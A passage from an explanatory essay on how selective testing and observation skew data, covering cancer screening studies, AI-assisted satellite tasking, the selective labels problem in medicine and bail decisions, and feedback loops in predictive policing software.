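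Prostate cancer is their leading example. Many older men have slow-growing tumours that would never harm them, and a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) can lead to a biopsy that finds one. Mulcahy's *For Five Cancers, Screening Skews Risk Factors* (2018) recounts that diagnoses soared between the mid-1980s and the early 1990s and then declined. Welch and Brawley argue that testing was responsible, because no known biological process could explain such a rapid rise and fall. Unlike the chemical weapons in Iraq, the extra cases were real, since the biopsies did find cancer cells, but the diagnoses exaggerated the growth of dangerous disease.

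Scrutiny can also distort what doctors believe causes a cancer. Men whose relatives had prostate cancer are more likely to get a PSA test, so more of them have biopsies and are diagnosed. The urologist Peter Albertsen observed that these diagnoses then appear to confirm the belief that prompted the tests, in an editorial quoted by SWOG (2017), a network that runs cancer trials.

A widely repeated estimate of this effect appears in a January 2018 article from the medical news site STAT, republished by PBS. According to the article, a 2016 study found that the risk from family history "has been overestimated by nearly half". The study, *Biases in Recommendations for and Acceptance of Prostate Biopsy* (Tangen and colleagues, 2016), reports somewhat different figures.

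Tangen and colleagues compared the placebo groups of two large US trials that tested whether drugs or supplements could prevent prostate cancer. In the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial (PCPT), most participants had a biopsy at the end, whatever their earlier tests had shown. In the other trial, SELECT, men had biopsies only if they and their doctors chose to, much as in ordinary care. The analysis covered more than 17,000 men, over 2,200 of whom had been diagnosed with prostate cancer, according to *Matching up cancer risk with reality* (2016), an account from the lead researcher's institute, Fred Hutch.

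The researchers first found that men with a family history had biopsies at a rate 52% higher than other men of the same age with similar test results. The researchers then estimated how strongly each risk factor was associated with cancer in each trial, using odds ratios. An odds ratio compares the odds of cancer with and without the factor, so 1 means no difference. The table's figures come from Healio's *Understanding of prostate cancer risk factors may be flawed* (2016).

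| Factor | Chance of having a biopsy | Odds ratio in SELECT, where biopsies were optional | Odds ratio in PCPT, where most men had one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family history | 52% higher rate | 2.2 | 1.41 |
| Each additional unit of PSA | Higher | 3.02 | 1.77 |
| Taking statins | 15% higher rate (aspirin or statins) | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Body mass index of 25 to 29 | Lower | 1.19 | 0.91 to 1.01 |

The estimate for family history was 56% higher in SELECT than in PCPT. The gap is wider when only the increase in odds is compared, which was 120% in SELECT and 41% in PCPT. "Nearly half" is a loose description of either comparison. Even so, family history is a real risk factor, and ordinary testing makes it look considerably stronger than it is.

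The effort relation predicts this gap rather well. Multiplying the PCPT figure of 1.41 by 1.52, to account for the 52% higher biopsy rate, gives 2.14, close to the 2.2 in SELECT. This is only a rough check, because a biopsy rate and an odds ratio for cancer are different measures.

The same calculation fails for statins, which lower cholesterol. Men who took aspirin or statins were slightly more likely to have a biopsy, so they should have had more diagnoses in SELECT, but statins seemed to cut the odds of cancer by 35% there and made almost no difference in PCPT. The calculation also fails for overweight men, who had fewer biopsies but a higher odds ratio in SELECT. The two trials enrolled different men, and other differences between them may have affected the results. Fred Hutch quotes Catherine Tangen, the lead author, as saying the team did not know how all the factors behind biopsy decisions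 worked together.

Optional testing can also hide a risk. Tangen and colleagues found that the odds ratio for Black men compared with other men was 1.83 in PCPT but only 1.20 in SELECT. A model trained on records like those from SELECT would give too much weight to family history and too little to being Black. If doctors then used its scores to decide whom to test, the new diagnoses would tend to preserve both errors.

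The researchers suspect that the bias is larger elsewhere, because men in both trials were screened regularly, which evens out some of the differences in who gets tested. Fred Hutch's *Accounting for variations in prostate biopsy recommendation and acceptance* (2019) describes a follow-up in which they tried to correct for missing biopsies by using a risk calculator to estimate the probability of cancer in men who had not had a biopsy.

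The evidence for other cancers is less direct. In the United States, women are about three times as likely as men to be diagnosed with thyroid cancer, but die of it at almost the same rate. Welch and Brawley suggest that women see doctors more often, so doctors find more harmless tumours in them. Equal death rates fit this explanation but do not prove it, because women could get the disease more often and be more likely to survive it.

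Breast cancer shows how a pattern in diagnoses can lead researchers to look in the wrong place. Women in the best-educated and richest fifth of US neighbourhoods are twice as likely to receive a diagnosis, and reports of clusters in wealthy areas led the government and others to spend tens of millions of dollars looking for the cause. PBS recounts that the studies found no link to suspected causes such as pesticides or hazardous waste sites. Wealthier women have more mammograms and other scans, which could explain much of the difference, though nobody has tested this by screening rich and poor women equally. The extra research did not confirm the original belief, because researchers were looking for an environmental cause, not for more diagnoses.

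Welch and Brawley therefore want studies of risk factors to count cancer deaths instead of diagnoses, because deaths depend much less on how hard anyone looked for the disease. But deaths are rarer and come years later, so researchers need more participants and more time.

### AI in satellite tasking

The numbers of satellites and images have grown enormously since 2002, and AI now helps intelligence agencies manage both. Its effect on collection depends on whether it analyses images that satellites have already taken, recommends what they should photograph next or controls the satellites itself. Two US agencies have described their work on all three uses.

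NGA's best-known system, Maven, uses computer vision to find and identify objects in satellite pictures and video. Whitworth (2025), then NGA's director, said in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* that Maven had 20,000 active users, more than four times as many as in March 2024, and that the agency was making millions of detections a day. His successor, Bredenkamp (2026), told Congress in *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement* that analysts use tools like Maven to detect objects automatically so that they can sort through images faster.

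A system that only analyses data can still affect collection if its results reach the people who plan what to collect. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, an undated overview, describes alerts that go to collectors as well as analysts. Maven also changes the chance of detection. If a new version recognises a type of truck that the old one missed, sightings will jump even if the numbers of trucks and images stay the same.

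The same overview describes the agency's plans for AI that recommends what to collect. The planned service "will continuously present options for the collection managers", taking account of what the satellites can do, standing needs and current events. The overview presents the service as an objective and does not show that it is in use. If it works as described, people will still decide what to collect, but they will choose from a list that software has drawn up.

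For now, NGA emphasises cooperation between people. In March 2026 testimony, NGA (2026) described a centre at its headquarters that brings together real-time collection for the military and the intelligence agencies, where its experts sit beside their partners. This arrangement addresses the failure in 2002, when the people who took the pictures didn't tell analysts that they were taking more. Whitworth said that staff at the centre make sure "we know the entire denominator", which the tanker-truck analysts lacked. But the concern he stated was paying for the same image twice. To avoid the earlier mistake, analysts would also need to know how often satellites had photographed each site.

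Requests for new images are also getting easier to make. Whitworth reported that in two exercises, a simplified interface cut the time to create a request from 60 minutes to 5. He did not describe the interface as AI, but it could speed up the slower of Stray's two loops, in which analysts' interests determine what agencies collect.

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which operates US spy satellites, has gone furthest towards letting AI direct them. A partly declassified document (NRO, 2019) describes an earlier programme, Sentient, which investigated using machine learning and automated alerts in tasking. More recently, the office has launched over 200 satellites in about two years, too many for people to control one by one. In Breaking Defense's *NRO needs AI to manage more than 200 (and counting) satellites* (2025), the NRO's director, Chris Scolese, describes a future system that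 could take a question, such as how many ships are in the Taiwan Strait, decide which sensors to point where, and combine the results into a report. In September 2025 this was still a goal, but the office was already testing satellites that could make some decisions on their own.

By April 2026, the office was describing some of this as already happening. The NRO (2026) reported that AI and machine learning enable its satellites to carry out "adaptive tasking" and operate autonomously. In that announcement, it said its new constellation had made more than 400,000 collections in 2025, but not how many of them AI had chosen or how much freedom it had in choosing. In May, the NRO (2026) presented AI as a way to make tasking "conversational" and quoted Scolese on the need to verify that a model's outputs are correct.

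Checking each output would not be enough to prevent the error of 2002, because every sighting of a Samarra-type truck could have been correct and the conclusion that there were more of them could still have been wrong. Satellites that adapt quickly may make this error harder to notice, because within hours each detection can affect how many images they take of a site, before any analyst has reviewed the detection.

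Suppose satellites photograph 100 empty depots once each, and a detector wrongly reports a missile launcher in 5% of the images. It flags five depots, and the satellites take ten more images of each. If the errors are independent, about two of the five will produce at least one more false alarm. If the detector has instead mistaken a fixed object at each depot, such as a water tank, for a launcher, it will repeat the error in every new image, and each depot will have 11 detections. The other 95 depots will have one image each and no detections. The launchers will seem well established to an analyst who sees only the detections.

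Automation also has an advantage over the system of 2002, because software that points a satellite can record every image taken, including those that show nothing. These records would supply the measure of effort that the calculation needs. But satellite time will remain scarce. In August 2026, the NRO (2026) quoted its second-in-command as saying that its capability was considerable but "not infinite", so every additional look at a suspicious depot takes time that could have been used to look at a place nobody suspects.

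None of these official statements and press reports describes a case of AI producing self-confirming intelligence. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because agencies rarely publish their mistakes and the systems are new. The error over the tanker trucks became public only after a war gave inspectors access to the depots and a presidential commission examined the agencies' files.

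## Outcomes that are never observed: the selective labels problem

Counting satellite images corrects for how often an agency photographed a depot, but not for its unrecorded reasons for photographing it when it did. This problem is common in medicine, because doctors test the patients who worry them, often for reasons they don't record.

Three symbols are enough to state the problem. X is everything the record contains about a patient before the decision, such as age, symptoms and past results. T is the decision that determines whether anybody sees the outcome, 1 if the doctor orders a test and 0 if not. Y is the outcome, 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. Every patient has a Y, but the record contains it only when T is 1.

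The hospital wants to know E[Y | X], the share of all patients with a given record who are ill. A model trained on test results estimates E[Y | X, T = 1], the share who are ill among patients with that record whom doctors chose to test. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, describe this as a change of question, from whether a patient is likely to be ill to whether a patient whom a doctor already suspects of being ill really is.

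Test results can still give the right answer if two conditions hold. First, T must not depend on unrecorded reasons, so that among patients with the same record, who gets tested is unrelated to who is ill, and E[Y | X, T = 1] equals E[Y | X]. Second, there must be overlap, meaning that every kind of patient has some chance of being tested. Without overlap, some kinds of patient have no test results, and the model has to extrapolate from people with different records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact estimates of an algorithm's performance when both conditions hold, but only a range if a judge or doctor sees more than the record contains.

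### A thousand patients with the same record

Suppose 1,000 patients arrive at a hospital with identical records. Doctors test the 200 who look ill, and 60 of them (30%) turn out to have the disease. Of the other 800, 40 (5%) have it too, but nobody finds out. The true rate is the average of the two groups, weighted by their size:

E[Y | X] = 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

| How the model treats untested patients | Calculation | Estimated risk |
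|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 60 of 200 | 30% |
| Counts them as healthy | 60 of 1,000 | 6% |
| Knows their true outcomes | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |

The hospital cannot fill in the last row. Its data fit any rate from 6%, if all 800 untested patients are healthy, to 86%, if all of them are ill. Adding more patients would not narrow this range, because the same share of outcomes would still be missing.

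A common correction is inverse-probability weighting, which weights each observation by one divided by its chance of having been collected. Here, each patient seems to have had a one-in-five chance of being tested, so each tested patient counts five times. The 60 positive results become 300 out of 1,000, and the estimate is still 30%. The weights cannot correct for factors missing from the records, even though overlap holds in the records themselves.

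Writing down who looks ill would only partly solve the problem. The model could then correctly predict a 30% risk for patients who look ill. It would still have no results for the others, because doctors tested none of them, so the remaining problem would be a lack of overlap.

Sometimes a range is enough to make a decision. If the hospital would test anyone with a risk above 5%, even the lowest possible rate of 6% justifies testing these patients. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates such ranges for the average loss in the worst cases, and works out which missing outcomes would narrow the range most for the money spent collecting them.

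### What lenient judges reveal

Bail decisions hide outcomes in much the same way. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear or commit another crime only if the defendant is free before trial. The judge only partly decides who is released, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, because the judge may set an amount of money that the defendant then has to pay. Whether the outcome is observed can therefore depend on the defendant's finances as well as on the judge's view of the risk.

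In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) used bail decisions to study how to tell whether an algorithm would decide better than judges who have information it lacks. Their method, contraction, relies on some judges releasing more people than others.

Suppose a lenient judge hears 100 cases and releases 90 defendants, of whom 18 later miss their court date. A stricter judge hears 100 similar cases and releases 70, of whom 12 miss theirs. To test the algorithm at the stricter judge's release rate, the researchers start with the lenient judge's 90 released defendants and treat the 20 that the algorithm rates as riskiest as if they had been jailed. They know whether each of the 90 missed court, because all of them were actually released. If 11 of the 20 missed court, 7 failures remain among the other 70 defendants and the algorithm has done better than the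 stricter judge, but if only 5 did, 13 failures remain and it has done worse.

The comparison is fair only if judges receive cases at random. Otherwise, the lenient judge might have had safer defendants. That judge must also have decided enough cases. The comparison keeps the 10 people this judge jailed in jail, although the algorithm might have released some of them, because nobody knows what they would have done if released. The estimate is therefore better the more the algorithm agrees with the lenient judge about whom to jail. Because those outcomes are unknown, contraction also cannot evaluate a policy that releases more than 90% of defendants.

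### Cases on which all the experts agree

Contraction depends on judges disagreeing, but they all agree on some cases. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that such agreement is typical of selective labels and is one reason standard corrections often fail. The people who decide whether an outcome becomes visible are trying to predict that outcome, so the cases they find easiest to rule out never get a label. Overlap fails for these cases even if the record contains everything the experts knew. Inverse-probability weighting cannot help, because there are no labeled cases of this kind to weight more heavily.

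Their remedy treats the experts' agreement as information. They first train a model to predict the experts' decision, which is possible because the record contains a decision for every case. Where this model gives less than a 5% chance that the experts would make a decision that reveals the outcome, the method fills in the outcome the experts evidently expected. It can then apply ordinary inverse-probability weights to the remaining cases.

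De-Arteaga and colleagues tried this on the first referral for each of 47,305 children reported to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, between 2010 and 2014. Call workers decided which referrals to investigate. For those they investigated, the data showed whether the child was placed outside the home within two years. The filled-in labels did not change the model's overall accuracy, probably because workers confidently dismissed only a few kinds of case. The model trained on investigated cases already rated those cases as fairly low risk.

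In a second version of the data, the researchers changed the decisions and outcomes so that workers confidently and correctly dismissed many more cases. A model trained only on investigated cases did badly on the dismissed ones. This showed up only when the researchers added the filled-in labels to the test data, which had otherwise covered only investigated cases.

The method assumes that experts who agree are right. If every hotline worker wrongly believed that a certain kind of family was safe, the method would record that belief as if it were an observed outcome, and the model would learn it. De-Arteaga and colleagues left such shared errors for later work. The method also does not account for unrecorded reasons behind experts' decisions.

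A more cautious approach keeps experts' guesses separate from observed outcomes. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), treatment decisions kept doctors from learning whether some patients would have recovered neurologically. The study tests its models on the known outcomes and, separately, on experts' guesses about the other patients.

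### Testing for heart attacks

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) looked at what later happened to patients whom doctors had not tested for a heart attack. Their main data covered 246,265 visits by 129,859 patients to the emergency department of a leading US hospital between 2010 and 2015.

Doctors tested patients after about 3% of visits. Some had a stress test, which monitors the heart while it works hard. Others had a catheterisation, in which a cardiologist injects dye into the heart's arteries and looks for a blockage on an X-ray. The researchers counted a test as positive if it led to treatment, usually a stent (a metal tube that reopens the artery). By this measure, 14.6% of tested patients were positive.

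The researchers trained a model to predict these results from 16,405 pieces of information available when a patient arrived, then applied it to other patients. They used it to find groups of patients for whom doctors might be making mistakes, and checked those groups against real outcomes rather than assuming the model was right when it disagreed with a doctor.

Finding wasteful tests was the easier part, because every tested patient has a result. Among the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, 1% were positive, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. Testing cost an average of $89,714 per year of life saved, which is usually considered good value, but it cost about $1.35 million in the lowest-risk fifth of tested patients and $46,017 in the highest-risk fifth. With a limit of $150,000 per year of life saved, the hospital would have dropped 62% of its tests.

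Doctors had also tested only 38% of the patients with the highest predicted risk, so the rest had no labels. If the model's predictions were taken literally, testing these untested high-risk patients would have produced 2,738 positive results, about ten times the 266 that doctors had found in the same data. The researchers considered this implausible.

The researchers could show part of what the model was missing. Doctors use an electrocardiogram (ECG), a quick recording of the heart's electrical activity, when deciding whom to test, but the main model didn't include it because many patients never had one. When the researchers added ECGs for the patients who had them, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of those patients, including all the untested patients at highest risk. Doctors often had a good reason not to order a test. The correction cannot simply be extended to patients without an ECG,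 because doctors also choose who gets one.

The researchers therefore looked for signs of missed heart attacks in the 30 days after a visit. They counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms, and heart damage or late treatment that pointed to a missed blockage. These events followed 1.1% of untested visits, below the 2% at which common clinical rules recommend considering a test. The rate was 15.6% in the group with the highest predicted risk and 6.8% in the next group. These two groups made up less than 1% of untested patients, but the rate was clearly above 2% in the top four groups, which made up 6.9% of them. The true rates may be higher, because the researchers learned of events other than deaths only if patients returned to the same health system.

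Doctors seem to have overlooked the risk to some patients altogether, rather than recognising it and deciding that the patients were too frail for treatment. They would normally give an ECG to anyone they suspected of heart trouble, since it is cheap, harmless and useful even if surgery is out of the question. Yet among the highest-risk patients who had no ECG, 4.3% suffered an adverse event, still more than twice the threshold.

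### Differences between shifts

The best evidence that more testing would have helped comes from a natural experiment, in which circumstances happen to vary much as a researcher might vary them on purpose. Patients don't choose which team is on duty when they arrive, and staff on some shifts test more than staff on others. Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared patients with similar predicted risk who arrived at similar times but during different shifts.

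Over the following year, patients on high-testing shifts did no better on average, but the high-risk patients among them did. The researchers estimated that moving the riskiest fifth of patients to the shifts that tested most would cut deaths within a year by 2.5 percentage points, from 7.7%, and reduce heart attacks and dangerous heart rhythms by about 42%. They left non-fatal events in the first month out of this comparison because patients who are in hospital for a test are more likely to get a heart diagnosis, even if they are no sicker.

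The comparison assumes that shifts affect later health only through testing and that similar patients arrive on each. Patients' predicted risk was almost the same across shifts. If busy or careless teams had been harming patients in other ways, lower-risk patients would probably have suffered too, but they did not. The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. In the researchers' statistical model, high-risk patients had a 5.8% chance of being tested on the quarter of shifts with the least testing and a 32.3% chance on the quarter with the most. A simpler measure gave a much smaller difference, from about 17% to 20% on a Monday evening.

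This experiment has the same limit as contraction. It provides no information about patients who would go untested even on the shift that tests the most, just as the most lenient judge's cases don't show what would happen if people whom every judge jails were released.

Estimates of how many tests are missing also vary widely. The study's preferred calculation would add 61% to the existing number of tests, but *Where machine learning fits into health and economics*, a set of slides by Obermeyer, gives 16%. The lower figure probably comes from the shift experiment, which implies an increase of 15.6%. The researchers repeated the analysis on 4.4 million visits by patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. They found missing tests equal to at least 17.9% of the existing number and judged 52.6% of existing tests wasteful. The Medicare data had no ECGs or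 shift times, so the researchers could not repeat the shift experiment.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer also examined what doctors get wrong. The formula that best predicted doctors' decisions used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted test results used 224. Patients who complained of chest pain, the textbook symptom, were 16 percentage points more likely to get a test than others with the same predicted risk. Test results therefore come disproportionately from patients with typical symptoms, and a model has the least data on the cases where doctors are most likely to miss something.

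### Trials of heart-attack tools

A natural experiment cannot show whether doctors would make better decisions if they had a prediction. The closest completed trial, RAPIDxAI, evaluated a different tool. According to the American College of Cardiology (2024), the trial randomly assigned 12 emergency departments in South Australia to use AI decision support or standard care. The departments treated 1,568 patients with the tool and 1,461 without it. The European Society of Cardiology (2024) reported that the tool did not reduce cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks or unplanned heart-related readmissions within six months. It also reported that doctors with the tool prescribed recommended drugs more often and used angiography, an X-ray of the arteries, more appropriately.

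The result is weak evidence about overlooked patients. Everyone in the trial had a raised level of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, so their doctors had already been suspicious enough to order a blood test. Many of the patients Mullainathan and Obermeyer were worried about had never been given that test.

A more direct test is planned. The NBER, a US economic research organisation, describes a randomised trial called HeartSpot, which will use an existing prediction model in emergency departments and measure both decisions and health. NIH's *Project 1* (2024), a record of US government funding, describes a version for patients with Alzheimer's disease and related dementias. Mullainathan and Obermeyer excluded patients with dementia from their study, so this trial would also show how well the approach works for them. Neither description gives results.

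Such trials can measure an improvement even though many outcomes stay hidden. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* discusses research by Ben-Michael and colleagues that shows how. Suppose a bank randomly splits 2,000 loan applications into two equal groups, and its staff see AI advice for only one of them. Later, 50 borrowers default in the group without advice and 40 in the group with it. Random assignment gives both groups about the same number of applicants who would default if they got a loan. With advice, the staff must therefore have turned down about 10 more of these applicants, though nobody knows how many they turned down in either group. In the same way, the bank can compare how many borrowers repaid to estimate how many good applicants it lost because of the advice. This works if the advice can affect an applicant's outcome only by changing whether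 they get the loan.

### When untested means healthy

Many medical datasets count patients without a test result as healthy, as in the second row of the table above. In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens (2024) study cases where doctors also test some groups more readily than others, a combination they call disparate censorship. For example, some definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, depend on a blood culture, so a patient who hasn't had a culture cannot count as having sepsis.

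If there are no unrecorded reasons for testing, the error has a simple form:

recorded rate = true rate × chance of a test

Suppose 10% of patients in each of two groups have a disease, and doctors test 40% of one group and 20% of the other. The recorded rates are 4% and 2%, so a model will learn that the second group has half the risk. If doctors then use the model to decide whom to test, they will test that group even less.

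Chang and Wiens cite older research finding that doctors tested women too little for heart disease, and warn that a model trained on records with this bias could recommend fewer tests for women. However, at the hospital that Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied, doctors tested women slightly more than the women's predicted risk warranted.

Chang and Wiens propose a correction that starts with an illness model, trained only on tested patients, and a testing model, which predicts who gets a test. It fills in each missing result with the illness model's estimate. It then refits the illness model so that its predictions match the filled-in results and, when multiplied by the chance of a test, also match the original record. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle. This lowers the estimated risk of untested patients most where testing is common, which offsets the advantage that heavily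 tested groups have in the record.

To check the method against known results, Chang and Wiens used data from 5,301 hospital patients, about 90% of whom had had a blood culture, and hid some of the results. The method reduced the difference in the model's performance between Black and White patients without making the model worse at ranking patients by risk. But the researchers had invented the testing rules that determined which results were hidden. The method also assumes that tested and untested patients with the same record are equally likely to be ill, which is false for the 1,000 patients above, and it cannot learn about patients who have no chance of a test.

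### Knowledge from outside the records

A hospital may be able to use data from outside its own test results to estimate how many of its untested patients are ill. If a reliable survey showed that 10% of patients like the 1,000 above are ill, there would be 100 cases among them. Doctors found 60, so the other 40 would be among the 800 untested patients, a rate of 5%.

*Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) builds this reasoning into a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of possible values for each unknown quantity and narrows that range as data come in. In the model, each patient's risk depends partly on the patient's record and partly on things only the doctor sees. The chance of a test rises with this risk but can also depend on other factors, such as income or screening policy.

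Balachandar and colleagues add two constraints. The prevalence constraint fixes the overall rate of the disease, as the survey does above. The expertise constraint assumes that doctors and patients choose tests sensibly in at least some respects. For instance, it might assume that a patient's height affects their chance of getting a cancer test only if it affects their risk of cancer. If taller patients then get more tests, the model can treat this as evidence about their risk. The researchers proved that, on average, fixing one unknown quantity never makes the estimates of the others less precise. In 200 simulated datasets, both constraints also generally brought the estimates closer to the truth.

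They then applied the model to 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Over ten years, 51% of the women had a mammogram, and 3% of those were diagnosed with breast cancer. The researchers set the overall rate at 2%. These rounded figures imply a rate of about 1% among the women who didn't have a mammogram, a third of the rate among those who did. The model's risk estimates predicted later diagnoses, and its account of who got tested matched known public health policies.

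The estimate for the untested group depends heavily on the outside figure. If the survey of the 1,000 patients had given 12% instead of 10%, the estimate would rise by half, from 5% to 7.5%. National cancer statistics are counts of diagnoses, which depend on how hard doctors look for cancer. Balachandar and colleagues allow for an approximate rate, but a rate that comes from the same selective testing would reintroduce the original problem.

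### When the model decides whom to test

Suppose the hospital adopts one of the two faulty models and tests exactly the patients whose predicted risk is at least 8%. The true risk is 10%, so all 1,000 patients should get a test.

The model that leaves out untested patients predicts 30%, so the hospital tests the next 1,000 patients with the same record. It finds 100 cases, and retraining lowers the estimate to 10%. The model that counts untested patients as healthy predicts 6%, so the hospital tests no patients with that record. The next year's data contain 1,000 such patients and no positive results, and retraining lowers the estimate to zero. Retraining corrects only the overestimate, because the underestimate prevents the tests that would reveal the mistake.

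With a strict cutoff, the decision to test depends only on the record, so unrecorded reasons no longer affect who is tested. But the cutoff also removes overlap, because patients below it have no chance of a test. Doctors who override the model restore some overlap, but mostly for patients who look ill, so unrecorded reasons influence testing again.

The same problem can arise inside an AI system. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) considers a design in which a predictor decides which proposed actions the system carries out and then learns from their results. If the predictor wrongly scores an action below the cutoff, the system never tries it and the score stays wrong. Randomizing only among actions above the cutoff would not help. Every candidate needs a minimum chance of selection, which in a hospital would mean testing a few patients whom the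 model rates as low-risk.

If the hospital will not do that, it can at least stop treating missing results as healthy ones. Valdrighi and colleagues keep a range of possible outcomes for each unlabeled case and train the model against the worst outcome in that range. They proved a limit on how far each retrained model can be from the one complete labels would have produced. The limit is tighter when fewer labels are missing and the ranges are narrower. Without outside knowledge, the range for each untested patient runs from certainly healthy to certainly ill. The hospital will learn about the 100 cases it is missing only if those patients come back sicker.

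## How retraining fixes a pattern in place: predictive policing

Predictive policing uses software to forecast crime so that police can decide where to go or whom to watch. A department that patrols where its records show the most crime faces the hospital's problem every day, because its patrols help determine what it records next. Some systems score people, but researchers have studied this feedback loop mainly in systems that score places.

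PredPol, founded in 2012, sold the best-known system of this kind in the United States. It divided a city into boxes 500 feet wide and gave officers a map of the riskiest ones for each shift. Jabri reports in *Algorithmic Policing* (2023) that the company advised officers to spend about six minutes an hour in these boxes, and that almost sixty US cities used the software by 2015.

### An earthquake model of crime

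PredPol borrowed its mathematics from the study of earthquakes, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. Burglars likewise tend to return to the same area, and gang violence leads to retaliation. The software gives each box a daily risk:

risk = baseline + the sum of θω × e^(−ω × days since the crime) over recorded crimes

The baseline is the box's usual crime rate. Each recorded crime adds a boost that starts at θω and fades faster the larger ω is. Over time, the boost from one crime adds up to θ, the average number of further crimes it sets off.

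Suppose θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 per day, so that a boost starts at 0.03 and halves about every week. One box has a baseline of 0.02 crimes a day and had one crime just now and another a week ago. Its risk is 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.015 = 0.065, so it outranks a box with a baseline of 0.05 and no recent crimes.

In practice, a crime in this formula is an entry in the police records, and the software estimates the baseline from the same entries. The formula has no term for how much effort police put into detecting crime.

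### The Oakland simulation

In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Isaac and Lum examined what this could mean for drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because health surveys provide data on drug use that doesn't come from the police. PredPol's founders had published their algorithm, so Isaac and Lum could run it themselves.

In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum explains that besides arrests, the study's records included drug incidents that had not led to an arrest. About 65% of them concerned possession. Accounts of the study often describe all of its data as arrests.

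For comparison, the researchers built a synthetic population, an artificial list of residents with the same make-up as the real city. Each resident had an age, gender, race, household income and home location in line with the 2010 census. The researchers used a 2011 national survey to estimate the probability that someone with that profile had used illegal drugs in the past year, then randomly labelled each resident a user or non-user according to that probability.

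The estimated rate of drug use was much the same across Oakland, but the police records clustered in West Oakland and along International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and many had low incomes. Whitcher's *Quantifying Injustice* quotes the researchers' finding that these neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. The algorithm's daily forecasts for 2011 picked the same neighbourhoods. Extra patrols would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was slightly higher among white residents.

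This result involves no feedback, since the algorithm only passed on a pattern already in the records. To add feedback, Isaac and Lum assumed that patrols sometimes found additional crimes in the boxes they visited, with a probability of 20% according to Isaac's *Human in the Loop* (2018). The algorithm then predicted a growing share of the city's crime in boxes it had already chosen.

The comparison with drug use assumes that people commit drug crimes near their homes and that national patterns hold in Oakland. Lum replies that most drug use takes place indoors, and that the feedback result doesn't depend on these estimates, because extra crimes found in the chosen boxes would distort even a perfect record. That is right, but the 20% figure is also an assumption, and it determines how strong the feedback is. The Markup (2021) notes that the study used none of PredPol's actual predictions.

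Some evidence supports the assumption that drug records depend on where police look for drugs. Isaac cites research on New York, where police moved their enforcement of marijuana laws from transit stations and tourist areas to public housing. The housing police recorded no arrests for public possession in 1994 and 3,769 in 2003, while arrests by the transit police fell from 499 in 1995 to 57.

### The urn model step by step

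Isaac and Lum showed that a pattern could strengthen. Ensign and colleagues asked where it would end. Their urn contains one ball for each recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B, and every day follows the same steps:

1. An officer draws a ball at random and patrols the area of that colour.
2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
3. The drawn ball goes back into the urn. If the officer found a crime, a new ball of the same colour goes in with it.

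An area with 60% of the balls therefore gets about 60% of the patrols. If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random value, which is not necessarily one half. That value comes from a beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each share is and whose shape depends only on the starting numbers of balls. The crime rate affects only how quickly the share settles.

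If the urn starts with 60 red and 40 black balls, like the records of the two districts in the restaurant example, the long-run share of red averages 60%, and about 95% of runs end between 50% and 69%. If it starts with one ball of each colour, the long-run share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Early finds matter most because the urn holds few balls when they are added. Once it holds thousands, one more makes almost no difference, so the split of patrols barely moves despite daily retraining.

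Now suppose a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. If patrols were proportional to crime, B would get 11 out of every 21, or 52.4%. When the urn holds equal numbers of balls for A and B, the next find comes from B with a probability of 52.4%, so B's share of the balls starts to rise. When that share reaches 52.4%, B has both more patrols and more crime per patrol, and the next find comes from B with a probability of 54.8%. When B has 90% of the balls, the probability is 90.8%. The probability always exceeds B's current share, so the share keeps drifting upwards. Ensign and colleagues proved that B eventually gets all the patrols.

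"Eventually" can be a very long time. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour and finds arrive at their average rates, B needs about 134,000 patrols to reach even 60%, which would take almost 370 years at one patrol a day. The theorem shows that the process has no tendency to correct itself, but not that a department with two nearly identical areas would soon stop patrolling one of them.

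The researchers also ran the model with data from Oakland, where the gaps were larger. They used the area with the most recorded drug incidents (609), the area with the second most (379) and a randomly chosen area (7). They based the true rates on Isaac and Lum's estimates of drug use, which implied 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day. They gave every ball a 1% chance of disappearing after each round, to imitate software that learns only from recent records.

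| Top area compared with | Its share of the starting records | Its correct share of patrols | Where the model ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second area | 61.6% | 56.7% | 100% |
| Random area | 98.9% | 61.0% | 100% |

The random area had almost two-thirds as much estimated drug use as the top area, but about 1% as many records. "Correct" means in proportion to crime, which is how the researchers assumed a department should divide its patrols. They found similar results when the balls never disappeared.

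### Discarding some of the finds

Ensign and colleagues correct this by leaving some of the officers' finds out of the record. After each find, the officer draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the second ball's colour differs from the first's. The record then includes only 10% of the finds from an area that gets 90% of the patrols, and 90% of the finds from the other area.

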